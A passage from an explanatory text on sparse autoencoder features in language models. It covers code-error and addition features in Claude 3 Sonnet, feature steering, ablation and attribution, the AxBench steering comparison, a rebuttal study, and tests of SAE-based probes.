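| A Python call that asks for a message to repeat −1 times | yes | it responds only to misspelt names |

Scheme is useful here because its code looks very different from Python's, with nested brackets and the plus sign in front of the numbers. In the wider text collection, the feature also fired on code that adds a string to a number, writes to a null pointer or asserts that 1 equals 2. Templeton and colleagues conclude that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors. They do not think it covers all of them, and suspect that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of error.

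The test would be stricter if it included a version of the program in which the function's second argument is also spelt "rihgt", so the code runs correctly despite the odd name. A feature for misspelt names in code should activate on this version, but a feature for errors should not.

### A feature that follows what a function does

A second feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. When a program defines a function called "bar" that adds its arguments, the feature fires on "bar" where the program uses it. It does not fire if "bar" multiplies its arguments instead. The name is the same in both cases, so the feature must depend on the definition.

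The researchers then defined "bar" indirectly. They wrote one function, "foo", that adds and another, "goo", that multiplies, and had "bar" call one of them. The feature fired on "bar" when "bar" called "foo" but not when it called "goo". Neither definition of "bar" contains a plus sign, so a feature for nearby plus signs would not explain the difference. By the middle layer, Sonnet had apparently combined the definition of "bar" with that of the function it calls to determine what "bar" does.

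These tests are more convincing than a list of strongly activating examples because each pair of programs differs in little except the property in question. However, the researchers published only a few cases, and they found this feature by looking for interesting behaviour in code. They do not estimate how many other features would pass such a test.

### Images, examples and general discussion

The SAE was trained only on text, yet many of its features also respond to images. Some fire strongly on many pictures regardless of what they show. When Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they therefore discarded every feature that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The most active remaining feature was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The next two were for places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth was for landmarks and nature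 trails.

Two features related to computer security responded to pictures that share a theme, but no words or syntax, with the text that activates them. One fires on vulnerable code and general discussion of security vulnerabilities, and also fired on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The other fires on discussions of backdoors in software, and also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These responses are less obvious than a bridge feature firing on a picture of a bridge, which could happen just because Sonnet recognises the object.

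The SAE cannot have learned these connections between images and text, since its training data included no images. Sonnet itself must produce similar activations for the picture and the text. It is unclear how often this happens, because the researchers chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

Some features for simpler concepts also respond to more than a single word. Many country features fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. Other features respond to a particular position in a list, whether the items are numbers, letters or people's names. These features do not fire on the first line of the test text, probably because that line doesn't yet show that the text is a list.

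Ordinary code features were less general. Templeton and colleagues took features that respond to basic elements of Python and tested them on other programming languages. Some also responded to Java, which is fairly similar to Python, but not to Haskell, which is less similar. The researchers suspect that more abstract features span more programming languages, but the code-error feature was the only example they had found. Researchers therefore need to check whether each feature is abstract, even in a dictionary that contains some very abstract ones.

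### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

None of these tests shows that Sonnet uses the features. As in the multilingual experiments, finding that out requires steering, which means changing a feature while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They passed the activation **x** through the SAE and split it into the reconstruction **x̂** and the error **x** − **x̂**.
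2. They set one feature to a chosen value *v*, left all the others alone, and let the decoder build a new reconstruction.
3. They added the original error back and gave the result to the rest of the model.
4. They repeated this at every token, including those the model wrote itself.

Since the decoder only adds up directions, the result is simple to write down. If *a*ᵢ is the feature's current activation and **d**ᵢ its direction, scaled to length one, then

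$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Without the original error, the output might change just because the reconstruction leaves out up to 35% of the variance.

In the earlier five-feature example, the French word *pont* had the activation (0.6, 2.0, −0.8), and the bridge feature was active at 0.4. Suppose that feature never rises above 1 in ordinary text, and we set it to five times this maximum:

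$$\mathbf{x}' = (0.6,\ 2.0,\ -0.8) + (5-0.4)\,(0.6,\ 0,\ -0.8) = (3.36,\ 2.0,\ -4.48)$$

The French component is still 2.0, but the vector is now about 2.7 times as long as before.

Templeton and colleagues also measured *v* in multiples of the feature's highest activation in the training data, and usually tried values between −10 and 10. The encoder never produces a negative value, but *v* can be set to one, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

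### Invented errors and false sums

The researchers set the code-error feature to three times its maximum and gave Sonnet a correct version of the addition function, with a call to add 1 and 2. Sonnet continued with an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. When they set the feature to −5 times its maximum and gave Sonnet the version with the misspelt variable, it continued with 3, the answer the function would have returned without the bug.

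The researchers then added Python's marker for a new line of input to the end of the faulty program. With the feature still set to −5, Sonnet rewrote the function and spelt the variable correctly. They warn that this behaviour is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

For the addition feature, the researchers asked Sonnet what a program would print if it called a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet normally explained the multiplication and answered 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. This effect is more specific than making the model talk about a topic. The 3 could also have come from continuing the sequence 1, 2, 3, but Sonnet's explanation makes that unlikely. Repeating the test with numbers such as 4 and 7 would settle which explanation is right.

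These experiments show that the feature directions can affect Sonnet's output in the way their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use, because getting interesting results typically required setting features to values that never occurred in the training data. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they needed such values because they changed only one feature, when several related ones would normally be active together. But a model may also respond to extreme activations in ways it never responds to normal ones. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would help show which effects are specific to a feature.

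### Ablation and attribution

In ablation, researchers set a feature to zero at one token and measure how much the model's preference for its answer changes. The preference is the difference between the scores, or logits, of two possible next tokens, such as "sad" and "happy". Ablation avoids extreme values, since nearly every feature is zero on nearly every token.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Each active feature at each token needs its own run through the model. With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 15 tokens would need 4,500 runs. Attribution, the gradient estimate described earlier, approximates all of these effects at once. With **g** again for the gradient of the score difference, the attribution of feature *i* is

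$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Attribution assumes that the score difference would keep changing at its current rate as the feature fell to zero. Suppose instead that the score difference rises one for one with the feature's activation up to 2 and then stays flat. If the feature is at 6, the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, but ablating the feature would lower the score difference by 2.

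Even so, the estimate works fairly well in practice. On the two prompts below, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation, compared with 0.12 for activation.

#### How John feels

The first prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. The researchers compared "sad" with "happy" as the next word. The same two features ranked highest by attribution and by ablation. One responds to people who want to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief and was active on "John feels", although the prompt mentions neither sadness nor grief.

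Ranking features by average activation was less informative. Several features that fired strongly on the token marking the start of the text ranked first, followed by the feature for wanting to be alone, one for "be" in phrases like "want to be", and one for the word "alone".

Since both of the top features affected the answer, Templeton and colleagues infer that Sonnet's middle layer already partly represented John's mood, and that later layers still used what he had said.

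#### Kobe Bryant's state capital

The second prompt was "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Sonnet correctly completes it with Sacramento, and the researchers compared this answer with Albany, the most likely alternative among single-token state capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all concepts a person might use to get from the player to the city.

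Most of these features would have been hard to find by activation, where the Lakers feature ranked 70th and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution.

The California and Los Angeles features hardly mattered for the earlier question about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, so they were not just generally related to Bryant. For that question, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors.

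This shows that the intermediate facts are present and affect the answer, but not that Sonnet derives them in sequence. All five features come from the same layer, and Sonnet could have recalled some of the facts directly from Bryant's name. A stronger test would be to replace the California feature with one for another state and check whether Sonnet names that state's capital, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped parts of the antonym task in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

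Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared Sacramento with other possible answers, the top features could be less obviously relevant, such as ones for trivia questions. On some other prompts, the top features mainly reflected the input or the output and revealed no interesting step in between. They suspect that Sonnet does most of the relevant computation for those prompts before or after the middle layer, where a dictionary for that layer alone cannot show it.

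### Features and steering vectors made from a few examples

Even an abstract feature that the model uses may not be the best tool for controlling the model. One simpler way to find a direction for a concept is to average the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream steers the model without an SAE.

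Templeton and colleagues compared steering with vectors and steering with features on seven concepts. They built each vector from a handful of examples, which would be enough to find the corresponding feature, and adjusted its strength by hand. The vectors steered Sonnet about as well as the features did for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, which included code errors, secrecy and sycophancy, only the features worked.

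This comparison favours the features, because the researchers picked seven cases in which steering with a feature had already worked. The vectors could at best match the features. The researchers also acknowledge that other methods might do as well as features or better with more examples. They still see the main advantage of a dictionary as that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance.

### A larger steering contest

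Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of using more examples in *AxBench*. They studied two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. A language model helped create 144 training examples for each concept, half of them containing the concept. The competing methods learned from these examples, while the standard SAE method used the feature with that label.

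To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards the concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_1}+\dfrac{1}{r_2}+\dfrac{1}{r_3}}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent response that ignores the concept also scores zero. For each method with adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

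| Method | Steering score, out of 2 | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
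| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Classifier that only counts words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting scored far higher than the SAE features. The difference between averages also scored higher than they did, though it is essentially the method that failed on five of Sonnet's seven concepts. Any response with three non-zero ratings scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six was acceptable on all three counts.

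Poor labels seem to explain much of the SAE's weakness on the detection task. Choosing a feature with the training examples instead of the label raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries contained features that could detect most of the concepts, but choosing by label often picked the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels are part of the problem, and note that Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss higher-level concepts.

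A classifier that only counted words scored an AUC of 0.914, nearly the same as the better-chosen features. A method could therefore do well here by recognising typical words, so a high AUC is not evidence of abstraction. Good detection also does not imply good steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst at steering, and choosing features that detected the concept better did not improve steering.

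Wu and colleagues got their main SAE results by adding a multiple of the feature direction at every token. *Qwen-Scope* steers the same way. It describes suppressing a Chinese-language feature when a model mixed Chinese into an English answer, and strengthening another feature to get a classical Chinese style, but it compares neither case with a simpler method. The Sonnet study fixed the feature at a set value, so the amount added depended on how active the feature already was. Wu and colleagues also tried this method, which scored only 0.088. It worked about twice as well in the 9B model as in the 2B one, so it might do better in a model like Sonnet, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

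### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the contest underestimated SAEs because it relied on the wrong features and labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they checked how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired. They dropped rare tags, kept features likely to affect the model's output, and selected the 50 best matches.

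On Gemma 2 9B, these features did much better in the *AxBench* steering test. For several forums, they scored about as well as LoRA had in the original contest, but prompting still scored higher. When the researchers looked only at whether responses included the concept, most of the gap between features and prompting disappeared. The labels therefore described what the features did to the output, even though the researchers had chosen them mainly by what the features responded to.

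Better labels accounted for only part of the improvement, since the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Neither leaving out the check on whether a feature affects the output nor using less sparse dictionaries made much difference.

The LoRA and feature scores are hard to compare directly because LoRA was tested on the original 500 concepts, while the features were tested on 50 topics that the dictionary was known to represent well. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the original concepts, perhaps because the labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The study does show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that labelled examples can identify them. But if the concept is known in advance and the examples already exist, training a direction on them is also an option.

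Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for practical use and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model. They consider it more useful for checking feature labels, because a label based on one dataset may reflect quirks of that dataset. If strengthening a feature labeled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball in response to unrelated instructions, the label is unlikely to be the result of such quirks.

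### Probing with features

A dictionary's features can also be used for detection. They might help most when labelled data are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that chooses among a few meaningful features has fewer ways to go wrong than one using thousands of raw coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from identifying basketball players to recognising front-page headlines.

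For each dataset, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations. They then tested whether someone who already had those five methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data.

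With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up 5% of the data. They also did not beat ordinary logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

Probes built from the features often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, as with the living-room sentences in French. The probe for that task used eight features, some of them irrelevant, such as one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the AUC by just 0.024. The main problem was that the living-room feature, though easy to label, was not abstract enough to carry over to French.

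Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues offer an explanation. The Anthropic study used a single dataset and took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. It did the same with each raw coordinate for the baseline, which works badly because single coordinates have no particular meaning. Across 60 datasets, taking the highest activation raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues then strengthened the baselines with a probe that learns which tokens in the text to attend to, that share fell to 8.7%.

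One experiment did favour a single feature over logistic regression. A dictionary of a million features contained one that fired on ungrammatical text, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the sentences it flagged were ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and their majority answer differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could also reveal these labelling mistakes, but on the mislabelled sentences the feature agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often. Both had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.
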